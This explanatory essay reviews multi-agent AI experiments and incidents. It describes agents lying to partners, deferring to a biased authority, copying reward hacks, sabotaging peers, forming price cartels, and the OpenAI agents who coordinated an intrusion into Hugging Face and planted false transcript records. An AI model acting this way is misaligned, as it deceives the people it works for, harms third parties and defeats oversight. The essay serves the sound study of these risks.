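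At least in this run, the lying did not lower the team's score, so it was compatible with the drone's instructions to maximise its own score whenever the team's score was unaffected. Like the kings who understated the size of the pool, the drone mainly used false reports to move gains from others to itself. An overseer who checked only the team's score would have found nothing wrong.

The instructions did limit the harm. The first drone could have sent the second to a cell worth −1 by reporting it as a 2. The second drone would then have lost 3 points instead of 1, but the team's score would also have fallen. The order of the first drone's goals kept it from lowering the team's score but not from harming its partner, which matters if the two drones belong to different owners.

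Huang and colleagues made lying easy by giving one agent all the information and the other no way to check it, so the rate of false reports is weak evidence of how often agents lie in less extreme conditions. But agents also can't check what they are told in a chain where each sees only what the previous one passes on. In this experiment, the coordinator already had the true values. Even if the first drone were no more honest, the coordinator could have removed its advantage by sending those values directly to the second drone.

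## When some agents shape what the others believe and do

The second drone was free to choose any cell, and the first drone got the best ones only because the second believed its reports. An agent has this kind of power, called influence, when it can change what others do by changing what they believe or what they take to be normal, while their permissions and payoffs stay the same. Influence can come from a title, greater numbers, false reports or setting an example.

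Influence, unlike direct control, depends on the listener. If agent A can shut agent B's door, B's beliefs don't matter, but if A can only tell B that the door is shut, A has a lot of power when B believes everything it hears and none when B tries the handle. A designer can therefore limit A's influence by changing B, although if B trusts nobody, it loses true reports along with false ones.

### A title in the instructions

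Huang and colleagues built a medical pipeline of five agents that work one after another. The first adds risk scores to a patient's record. The second applies clinical guidelines and arrives at the correct treatment, plan A. The third plays a senior clinician with strong biases and recommends the wrong treatment, plan B. The fourth checks for allergies, contraindications and dosing errors, and the fifth writes the final plan.

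In ten runs, the fourth and fifth agents chose plan A every time. In ten more runs, their instructions described the third agent as highly experienced but also said that authorities can be wrong, and both agents chose plan B every time.

The third agent made the same biased recommendation in both conditions, so its power over the treatment came entirely from a few words in other agents' instructions. An overseer who examined only the third agent could not have told whether the others ignored its advice or followed it in every case.

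The experimenters made the senior clinician wrong on purpose, so the result doesn't measure how often deference does harm. If the senior clinician were usually right, deferring to it would often help. The fourth agent's failure is more worrying, because its job was to catch errors. But its instructions limited it to procedural checks, which gave it little basis for rejecting a wrong plan that broke no dosing rule.

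### A leader the team can't see

In many commercial systems, the orchestrator is hidden. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) compared three kinds of five-agent team, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One had an acknowledged leader and one had no leader. In the third, one agent secretly edited the team's messages and resent them as automatic policy updates, while the other agents' instructions described them as equals.

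In 365 runs, the teams either debated how to respond to increasingly coercive demands from the building they lived in or reviewed a software specification that usually contained planted errors. The workers don't seem to have noticed the hidden orchestrator. A keyword search of their writing found 16 possible signs of awareness, all false alarms.

The agents could speak publicly or write private monologue. When all agents had long ethical instructions, monologue made up 44% of a hidden orchestrator's actions, compared with 22% for a visible leader. For workers, it made up 11% under a hidden orchestrator, 5% under a visible leader and 6% in teams of equals. Fukui interprets the increase in monologue as a form of dissociation. A simpler explanation for the orchestrator is that its instructions said the others couldn't directly see its statements, so it had little reason to speak publicly, but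 this doesn't explain the smaller increase among workers. Fukui's main index also counts protective and sexual keywords, and nobody has checked whether it tracks anything internal to the model.

Teams of all three kinds found at least one planted error in each of the 125 reviews of specifications that contained any. Fukui concludes that tests of output can miss internal distortion. However, the scoring also recorded hits in all 60 reviews of a clean specification, so it may have been too lenient to detect a difference between the teams. The experiment shows that a hidden orchestrator can easily rewrite a team's messages undetected, but not whether having one makes the team's work worse.

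### Outvoted

A majority can influence a model in the same way a title can. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito et al., 2026) distinguishes two reasons for siding with a majority. In informational conformity, which can be sensible, a model treats the others' answers as evidence about the truth. In normative conformity, it goes along with them because of social pressure.

Huang and colleagues had ten agents judge a breaking news story that was false. Seven searched popular outlets, which had spread the story widely, and three searched specialist sources, which carried the correction. After five rounds of discussion, a summary agent gave the final verdict, wrongly calling the story true in six of ten runs.

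How much seven against three should count depends on whether the agents' errors are independent. Suppose each agent is right 60% of the time and the story is as likely to be true as false to begin with. If the agents err independently, the odds that the story is true are

(0.6/0.4)^(7 − 3) ≈ 5 to 1

If the seven have all read the same viral post, they count as one witness, so the exponent becomes 1 − 3 and the odds fall to 4 to 9. The story is then probably false. AI agents are especially likely to create this illusion of independent support, because copies of one model often agree before communicating. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started work at the same time, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name.

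Following the majority can also correct mistakes. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, ten agents debated how to fix an overheating phone. Analysts who had read customer reviews wanted to slow down the processor, while software engineers who had found a bug wanted to patch it, which was the right answer. When the moderator initially favoured the patch but seven of the ten agents were analysts, it switched to slowing the processor in all four runs. When it initially favoured slowing the processor but seven were engineers, it switched to the patch in three of four runs. Huang and colleagues count both results as conformity, but in the second the moderator moved to the correct fix.

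A majority does the most damage when an agent outside it knows something decisive. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents had favoured the worse option, but facts that only individual agents had were enough to show that the other was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted, in 400 episodes for each model. A majority chose the better option about 85% of the time in groups running on Claude Mythos 5, but only 17% to 36% of the time with the other models, although a single agent that had all the facts was nearly always right.

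If a majority means at least three of the four votes, agents voting at random would give the better option a majority in 5 of 16 cases, or 31%. So the weaker groups did about as well as coin tosses, and some did worse. In the bargaining experiments, private knowledge gave a supplier an advantage it could use alone, but in a group that votes, the agent with the decisive fact has to mention it and the others have to give it weight. The scores don't show which of these steps failed.

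### One liar among four informants

Anthropic also tested agents that had reason to doubt what they heard. A listener made ten to fifteen decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scripted scouts, each of which reported part of the truth. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered, and the listener had no warning that any of them might be unreliable. Because the reports overlapped, a lie would sooner or later contradict an honest report. The second drone had only one source, so it could not compare reports in this way.

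As the scout lied more often, routing accuracy fell to about 62% for Anthropic's Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5. Anthropic compared the models with two policies, one that trusts every report and one that has perfect knowledge. Newer models closed more of the gap between these policies, and the ranking was the same in all four scenarios.

A real liar need not lie at a fixed rate. If it reported honestly until an important decision came up, it would leave fewer contradictions to find, and the listener would have good reason to trust it when it lied.

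### How cheating spreads

An agent can also influence others just by letting them see its work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code specifically to pass that test. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. About four fifths of them ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

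When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' code submissions, which were usually labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The cheating teammate had no rank and gave no orders, and some of its apparent influence came from the automatic checker. A third of team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the teams' instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, and team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. Copying also fell, from 96% to 68%, when a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

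But 68% is still high, so approval can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated. An accepted cheat shows other agents that cheating is tolerated and how to do it, and a rejected one still shows them how. Seeing honest work fail can also push agents towards cheating. When the record showed six honest teammates failing the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when it was empty.

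Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from a single agent. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

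Cheating on one problem didn't always carry over to the next. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But when individual agents solved two problems in one conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect seems to have come from the conversation itself.

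Honest agents also had influence, but it depended on timing. After a teammate posted a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

Models responded very differently to one accepted cheat in the record. GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and with an accepted cheat in view it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid mentions other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

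### Small groups that steer large ones

Cheating spread partly because it was the only way to pass, but a committed minority can also move a population towards a choice that has no advantage. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random, usually from a population of 24, and had each pick one of two letters. Both agents gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last few games, but the population still settled on one letter. The researchers then introduced committed agents that always played the other letter.

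The share of committed agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% (about one agent in 48) for Llama 3 70B to 67% for Llama 2 70B. A similar experiment with people supports a threshold of about 25%.

A minority of 2% can be enough when it pushes a population toward a letter the population already favors. For each model, populations starting from scratch tended to settle on one letter, the stronger one, even when individual agents had no initial preference. Small minorities succeeded in moving populations off the weaker letter, and populations running on Llama 3.1 abandoned their weaker letter even without any committed agents.

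Agents adopt the majority's choice even when they get no reward for doing so. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes research by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues in which agents saw everyone's choice between two meaningless options and then chose again. Most models tended towards the more popular option. Llama 3 70B agents could reach agreement only in groups of up to about 30, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still could in a group of 1,000, the largest tested.

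Social influence should be strongest in choices where an agent has no evidence to weigh against what the others are doing. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites warnings that language models behave inconsistently in social simulations.

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) tested a choice closer to a consequential one. Twelve agents, all running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, decided whether to escalate a security alert to a human or dismiss it. As in the letter game, they gained points for matching their partner, but they also had evidence about the alert. On a borderline alert, the honest agents' average probability of dismissing it was 61% when two of the twelve agents were committed to dismissal, 66% when four were and 68% when five were. The probability rose gradually, without the sudden conversions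 seen in the letter game.

After the researchers removed or replaced the committed agents, average behaviour moved back towards its original level, even after 30 rounds of pressure. A population that has switched letters has little to pull it back, whereas every agent in the security task could still read the evidence about the alert. (Recovery was uneven, and some populations later drifted back into mostly dismissing.)

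Magistrali and Shani also tested agents with an alert that an explicit rule forbade them to dismiss. A single agent followed the rule almost perfectly. When six committed agents kept dismissing the alert without arguing for it, the honest agents behaved much as the researchers had predicted from tests of a single agent. When the six added a persuasive argument, the honest agents dismissed the alert more often, at a rate about four percentage points off the researchers' forecast.

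Experiments with letters are therefore a reasonable guide to how agents settle questions that have no right answer, such as which file format to use or how to word routine messages. They are a much weaker guide to whether a minority can get agents to ignore clear evidence or break a rule. Vaid's agents did break an explicit rule, but they had a stronger reason than conformity, since no honest solution could pass.

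### What the orchestrator and its subordinates can't see

An orchestrator can direct other agents without persuading them, because it writes their instructions. When a principal delegates a task to an agent that knows things the principal doesn't and may have different goals, economists call this a principal-agent problem. An orchestrator is a principal to its subordinates and also the agent of a person or company. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that AI teams fit this description.

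Principal-agent theory separates two things the principal can't see. Hidden information exists before delegation, when an orchestrator can't be sure that the model it picks is as capable or well behaved as it looks. Hidden action comes after delegation, when the orchestrator gets a finished result but usually doesn't see everything the subordinate read or how it reasoned. Checking all of it would defeat the purpose of delegating. Agency loss is the gap between what the principal wanted and what it gets.

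Rauba and colleagues illustrate hidden action with a gold miner whose employer can't watch the work. A hard-working miner finds $2,000 of gold with probability 2/3 and otherwise $500, while an idle miner finds the larger amount with probability only 1/3. A miner on a fixed wage has no reason to work hard, so the employer can expect only $1,000 before paying the wage. A $100 bonus for a large find is worth $67 on average to a hard-working miner and $33 to an idle one, so hard work is worthwhile if the effort costs the miner no more than about $33. The employer's expected profit before the fixed wage then rises to $1,433.

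This kind of contract is only as good as the result it measures. Vaid's automatic checker worked much like one, except that the reward was acceptance instead of a bonus, and it encouraged code that passed a faulty test.

Subordinates can't see much of what the orchestrator does either. They may not know what the whole task is, what the other subordinates were asked to do or which of their messages the orchestrator passed on. In Fukui's hidden teams, they didn't know there was an orchestrator. This limited view helps explain why ethical limits got lost in the teams that Shen and colleagues studied, since a subordinate that has never seen the owner's request can't tell that the orchestrator left something out.

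The person directing a chain of agents can lose control because agents leave limits out of the instructions they pass on and warnings out of their reports back. If an instruction passes through three agents and each passes on a given limit 90% of the time, the limit gets through all three about 73% of the time.

There is evidence that models sometimes pursue their own goals, though so far most of it concerns models deceiving people. Rauba and colleagues base their argument on this evidence and extend it to models deceiving other models. Agency loss can also occur without conflicting goals. The last two agents in the medical pipeline had nothing to gain from plan B, so no bonus would have corrected them, and they needed a better way of weighing what they had heard.

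### Why more scepticism isn't enough

Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical would fix one failure and worsen another. It would help the listener in the lying-scout test doubt a source that the others contradict, but it would also make the group in the decisive-fact test less likely to believe the member who holds that fact and disagrees with everyone else.

Suppose a listener receives 100 reports that contradict what everyone else says. Half are lies, and half are true facts that nobody else has. If the listener believes a random fraction *t* of them, its expected number of mistakes is

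50*t* + 50(1 − *t*) = 50

The first term is the number of lies the listener believes, and the second is the number of truths it rejects. More scepticism lowers *t*, which only replaces one kind of mistake with the other. To make fewer mistakes, the listener has to tell lies from truths. A check that classifies each report correctly 80% of the time would cut the mistakes to 20.

Mythos 5 scored about 85% in both of Anthropic's tests, so a model can get better at resisting lies without ignoring lone dissenters. A model that had only become more distrustful in general could not have achieved that result. People also rely on institutions to guard against lies while still hearing dissenters. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with a stake in the outcome but protect a lone witness. Anthropic notes that agents don't yet have equivalent institutions.

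Distrust would also weaken the honest agents' warnings. In one of Vaid's experiments, a warning in the team chat cut the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. Agents that ignored their teammates' messages would have missed the warning.

Letting agents read one another's reasons has mixed effects too. On one of Magistrali and Shani's alerts, three committed agents with a persuasive argument raised the honest agents' probability of dismissing the alert by 21 percentage points when the honest agents saw only each other's decisions. When they could also read each other's reasons, the attack had almost no effect on average. But on another alert, seeing reasons made the honest agents more inclined to dismiss even without an attack. The attackers then had less effect, but the population still reached the point of mostly dismissing the alert sooner because it started closer to that point.

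## Conflict and collusion among agents of equal power

The biased clinician, the hidden orchestrators and the lying scout all had some advantage over the agents they influenced. Groups of equals can also be unsafe, because agents can wreck each other's work when their instructions clash and cooperate against outsiders when their interests coincide. This is a problem for the general argument for spreading power, which relies partly on the hope that no agent in such a group could dominate and each would keep the others in check.

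### Three agents, one codebase

An experiment by Anthropic closely resembled the earlier hypothetical server with three administrators. In each episode, three copies of one Claude model had four hours to rewrite the same Python program. Anthropic assigned each copy a different language, such as Rust or Go, and didn't mention the other copies. Each copy could change the machine that held the program and remove the others' access to it.

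The program could end up in only one language, so at most one agent could succeed. Every model soon took its colleagues' changes for deliberate obstruction and turned to sabotage. Agents shut down one another's software, disguised their own, and released malicious programs that continued the attack automatically. Anthropic had designed the experiment after seeing similar behaviour in real use.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted them into four outcomes: force, where one agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one gave up; a truce that all three agents accepted; and no resolution. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or were never resolved.

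The agents started with equal power, but that included the power to end the equality. Whoever revoked the others' access first had sole control from then on. This gives even a fairly peaceful agent a reason to strike. Suppose an agent values finishing its own task at 1, a negotiated settlement at 0.6 and being locked out at 0. (These numbers are invented.) Locking the others out guarantees that it finishes, but it counts the harm to its colleagues as a cost of 0.5, so a lockout is worth 0.5 and it would rather settle. If there is a probability *p* that someone locks it out while it waits, however, waiting is worth only

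0.6 × (1 − *p*)

and striking first is better whenever *p* is above 1/6. The other agents can make the same calculation, which gives each of them more reason to expect an attack. One copy of Mythos Preview weighed a lockout in a similar way. It considered the step very aggressive, but the alternative it saw was an endless fight that would leave the program unusable.

More capable models could also use force faster. In some episodes, a Mythos agent locked the others out first, then restored their access and made peace. Anthropic's truce rate therefore includes cases in which one agent briefly had complete control and chose to give it up. Giving up control was a good outcome, but the other two agents had no way to make it happen.

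In many of the truces, the agents sensibly removed their malicious code, left notes apologising for it and asked a human to decide. In several episodes, however, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves with a contest to see which language ran the program fastest. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". When Rust won, the other two agents conceded and abandoned their users' instructions.

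Two of the three instructions had to fail in any case, so the users lost only the choice of which one to carry out. Anthropic counts a truce as a success in its figures whether the agents hand the decision to a person or make it among themselves. A developer who wants agents to remain under human control would need to count those two outcomes separately.

Anthropic has some evidence on whether a chain of command would have helped, from a different experiment in which groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game together. Some groups organised themselves, some had prescribed roles, and some had a "CEO" whose assignments the others were told to follow. These instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. The experiment is a weak test of hierarchy because the CEO's authority came only from a line in a prompt.

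The choice of model mattered more. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few were merged, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes merged, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still merged most of their work. A low level of conflict among agents of equal power can therefore just mean that they are working separately.

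### Why equal sellers should undercut each other

Unlike the three programmers, sellers in a market have a common interest, since they all earn more if prices stay high. Economists use the Bertrand game, named after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, to study the temptation to undercut the other sellers. Each seller names a price, the seller with the lowest price gets the whole sale, and sellers tied for the lowest price share it.

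Suppose three sellers can each supply a product at a cost of 10. If all three charge 15, they split a profit of 5, so each earns 1.67. A seller that drops to 14 takes the whole sale and earns 4. The others now earn nothing, so one of them drops to 13, and so on down to 10, below which they would sell at a loss. When all three charge 10, none can gain by changing its own price, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Competition between equal sellers has left them with no profit and given buyers the lowest price that covers the cost.

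The outcome can change when the same sellers meet again and again. Suppose the others would punish a price cut by selling at cost for the rest of the game. Dropping from 15 to 14 then gains a seller 2.33 once and costs it 1.67 in every later round, so it pays only in the last two rounds. With eight sellers, each one's share of the profit is only 0.63, and a price cut pays in any of the last six rounds. Larger cartels should therefore be harder to hold together. (If everyone knows which round is the last, strict backward reasoning destroys the agreement from the start, much as it did for the o4-mini peasants. Real markets seldom have a known last round.)

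### Sellers that stop competing

Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a game of this kind, all with the same wholesale cost and each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One said in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices up without an agreement. Identical prices alone don't prove it, because sellers with equal costs also charge identical prices when they compete as hard as possible. The important figure is how far the price stayed above cost, which Anthropic doesn't give.

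Huang and colleagues had three sellers, each with a cost of 10, set prices over ten rounds. Each seller could send the others a non-binding public message. The study counted a run as collusion if prices rose steadily or if the winning price stayed at 15 or more. The sellers colluded in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none when also advised to value long-term returns, and in three when given both that advice and a patient, reward-seeking persona.

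The persona may have made the difference, since patience makes punishment effective. But the gap between none and three out of five could easily be due to chance, and a steady rise from a low starting price counts as collusion even if buyers never pay much more than cost. The safest conclusion is that, under almost the same conditions, agents of equal power sometimes collude without being told to and sometimes compete.

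Equality can even make a cartel easier to maintain. If one of the three sellers had a cost of 6 instead of 10, its third of the sales in a cartel at 15 would earn it 3 a round. By charging 9.99, it could take the whole market and earn 3.99, and the others couldn't match that price without losing money. That seller would have no reason to join the cartel, and buyers would pay 9.99 instead of 15. The lower price lasts only while the weaker sellers remain a threat, because a seller with no competitors could raise its price.

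### The same choice at the same time

Agents can also harm one another without conflict or agreement, by thinking alike. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

Each agent had a reason to do this, because an agent that asks 30 times a second has a much better chance of being next if the others ask once a second. When they all do it, nobody has an advantage and the requests overload the system. No agent benefited, unlike in the earlier queue for a graphics processor, where two agents shut out a third.

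Copies of one model with similar instructions tend to have the same idea, while people in the same position would probably vary more. Some would wait, some would try at odd hours, and some would give up. When Anthropic told a group of agents to make something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could have warned each other. In a repeated game where agents could promise to cooperate, they all broke their promises in the same round.

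If eight agents each choose at random among eight equally good servers, they use about five of the servers on average, and the chance that all eight choose the same one is about 1 in 2 million. If they instead reason identically from identical information, they are certain to choose the same one. More intelligence doesn't help, because no server is better than the others. The agents need something that distinguishes them, such as a random delay or an agreed order, though an agreed order makes them slightly unequal.

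Anthropic expects agents in real use to be more varied, since they will have different histories and developers, but still much more alike than people. It suggests a central forum where agents could agree on good practices, but notes that this would depend on what the agents want. An incident at OpenAI the month before illustrates the other possibility.

### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck on their tasks found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal service for distributing software. They also got onto the internet, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and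 obtained some private data.

According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's production systems were compromised on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with the discovery and mentions a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI says it first noticed suspicious activity on 19 July. It told Hugging Face on 20 July that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

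OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

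The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how an automatic scorer worked. They had worked out a way to produce the answers to their tasks within hours, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had found them by the intended method. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

### How equals acquired leaders

OpenAI had not put any of these agents in charge of the others, but a hierarchy formed within a day. The agent that had started the main message board handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. METR estimates that the newcomer then sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that could be traced back to the newcomer.

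This leader also took advantage of agents that were near the end of their budgets. It appointed recruiters to find them and press them to run experiments for the good of the group, though these could ruin the agents' own tasks. The group developed rules to manage such work, including holds and vetoes, and often followed them. But the rules were easy to abuse. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

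An agent could set aside its own judgement when another agent gave it permission. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. The second agent was a peer with no authority, whereas the designers of the medical pipeline had at least given the clinician a title.

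Some agents read the board and refused to take part, and some argued against particular tactics. Anderson, writing on the day OpenAI published its account, knew of no agent that had tried to report or stop the group. OpenAI's account says some agents took destructive action to block the transfer of private data, which is a partial exception.

### What the incident can and can't show

The message board may have spread the attack mainly among agents that were already willing to break rules, rather than corrupting well-behaved ones. METR found that of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined the attack. But Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The participants also made up at most a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI had launched.

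Impossible tasks seem to have played a large part. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This fits Anderson's suggestion that agents recruit others when they can't reach a goal alone. Anderson also expects such groups to form around increasingly ambitious goals, but this one only cheated on a test. The failures were far from independent, because many agents ran on the same model, faced the same kind of hopeless task, and then began to influence one another.

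It is also unclear how much the agents gained by working together. METR believes the group achieved things that a lone agent probably couldn't have, such as learning what the scorer did after an agent had submitted its work and been shut down. It is less sure how much of the coordination was useful rather than distracting. In a separate Anthropic test, 45 cooperating agents found 266 software vulnerabilities, while agents working separately found 21, but the cooperating group processed about four times as much text and searched more widely. In the areas both searched, the cost per vulnerability was similar. Anderson thinks cooperation helps more in a real attack, which may depend on combining several discoveries before the defenders react.

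METR's evidence has gaps. The investigation concentrated on 7–13 July and did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or what happened later inside OpenAI's network. The researchers had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the transcripts, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records planted by agents, though all the ones the researchers noticed were small tests. Many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why, so it is unclear how far the attack would otherwise have gone.

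The conditions were also unusual because OpenAI had run these tests without the safeguards its customers' models have. In a later test, adding the production version's instructions and software in some cases made models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Better monitoring would also have helped. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board, but the people who handled the July outage it caused didn't understand what it meant.

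### A smaller case at the UK AI Security Institute

On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, detected unusual traffic leaving one of its tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

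In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. The agents were again supposed to be independent, but one left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. Other agents found and used accounts and materials it had left behind.

These agents did not break out of their test environment. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. A faulty prompt also led some of them to believe that no legitimate solution existed, although others misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI found no real-world harm from the misbehavior. It doesn't yet know to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

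Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so the total can be misleading, and 17 against two is a poor comparison between the models. The case is much weaker evidence about groups than OpenAI's, but it does show agents from another developer helping each other without being asked.

### Cooperate with whom?

Mythos 5 produced the most truces in the codebase experiment and most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's. No one has shown that the same disposition causes both, but a model could both cooperate well with other agents and help them do things it shouldn't. A truce and a cartel are similar agreements in which rivals stop competing, although the truce saves the users' program while the cartel raises prices for buyers.

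This makes it hard to decide how to train agents, and Anderson describes how several methods can go wrong. Training agents to work under an orchestrator may teach them to adopt any goal another agent gives them. OpenAI believes that this kind of training led to the unauthorised communication, which became more frequent during one of the training runs behind its research model. Rewarding each agent for its own contribution to a team encourages it to exaggerate that contribution or hide its work from the other agents. Training agents to compete can make them harder to exploit, but also more likely to exploit others.

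The best evidence for this last danger comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs. Several models compete in much the same vending-machine business that Li and colleagues simulated. According to Anderson, Anthropic had trained some Claude models in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. In the Arena, Claude lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds. Anthropic attributed this behavior to the training, which it left out of Claude Opus 4.8.

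Anderson writes that the behaviour then disappeared, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined price cartels, though less often than its predecessors, and that it also made less money. This illustrates the trade-off between avoiding collusion and making money, but a new model differs from the last in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of one kind of training.

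The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Like the agents in the codebase, it started out equal in power to its competitors, but it planned to make one of them a dependent customer whose supplies it would control.

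Cartels in the Arena are not always stable. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 competed on a simulated San Francisco street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechFeed puts the final balances at about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. One contest can't show that GPT-5.6 Sol finished ahead because it broke the agreement, but in the Bertrand game a seller can gain by undercutting an agreed price, and customers benefit from the lower price. Training agents to keep their promises to each other would therefore make their cartels last longer.

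OpenAI now plans to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to keep to their original task and permissions, even when other agents are persuasive. This training should help an agent when a stranger gives it a six-minute deadline. Taken too far, the training would produce agents like those in the codebase experiment that stuck to their instructions until someone locked them out. Anderson also warns that agents trained to resist exploitation may become more attached to their current goals, and so harder for people to correct.

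OpenAI also plans to reward agents for stopping safely or asking for clarification when a task is broken or impossible. This avoids part of the dilemma, because an agent that stops and asks a person doesn't have to decide whether to trust the other agents or defeat them. It would help both the agents with unsolvable tests and those with incompatible instructions, provided that someone answers. It would do little about cartels, because a selling agent would be asking its owner, who profits from the higher price.

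## Whether several powerful AI systems are safer than one

People could switch off the computers that ran the agents in these experiments and incidents. They may not be able to switch off a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. If superintelligences come to shape the future, there could be one (a unipolar outcome) or several (a multipolar outcome), and people might keep more control in one case than in the other.

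### Safety in numbers

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that several would probably be safer. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. If there is only one superintelligence, people are safe only if it is aligned, meaning that its values match theirs.
2. If there are many, some will be aligned even if most are not.
3. Those few can protect people, or people can gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.
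4. The superintelligences are unlikely to fight one another for long.

In one thought experiment, each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned. A lone superintelligence would then have only a 10% chance of being on humanity's side, while in a large population about a tenth of the systems would be.

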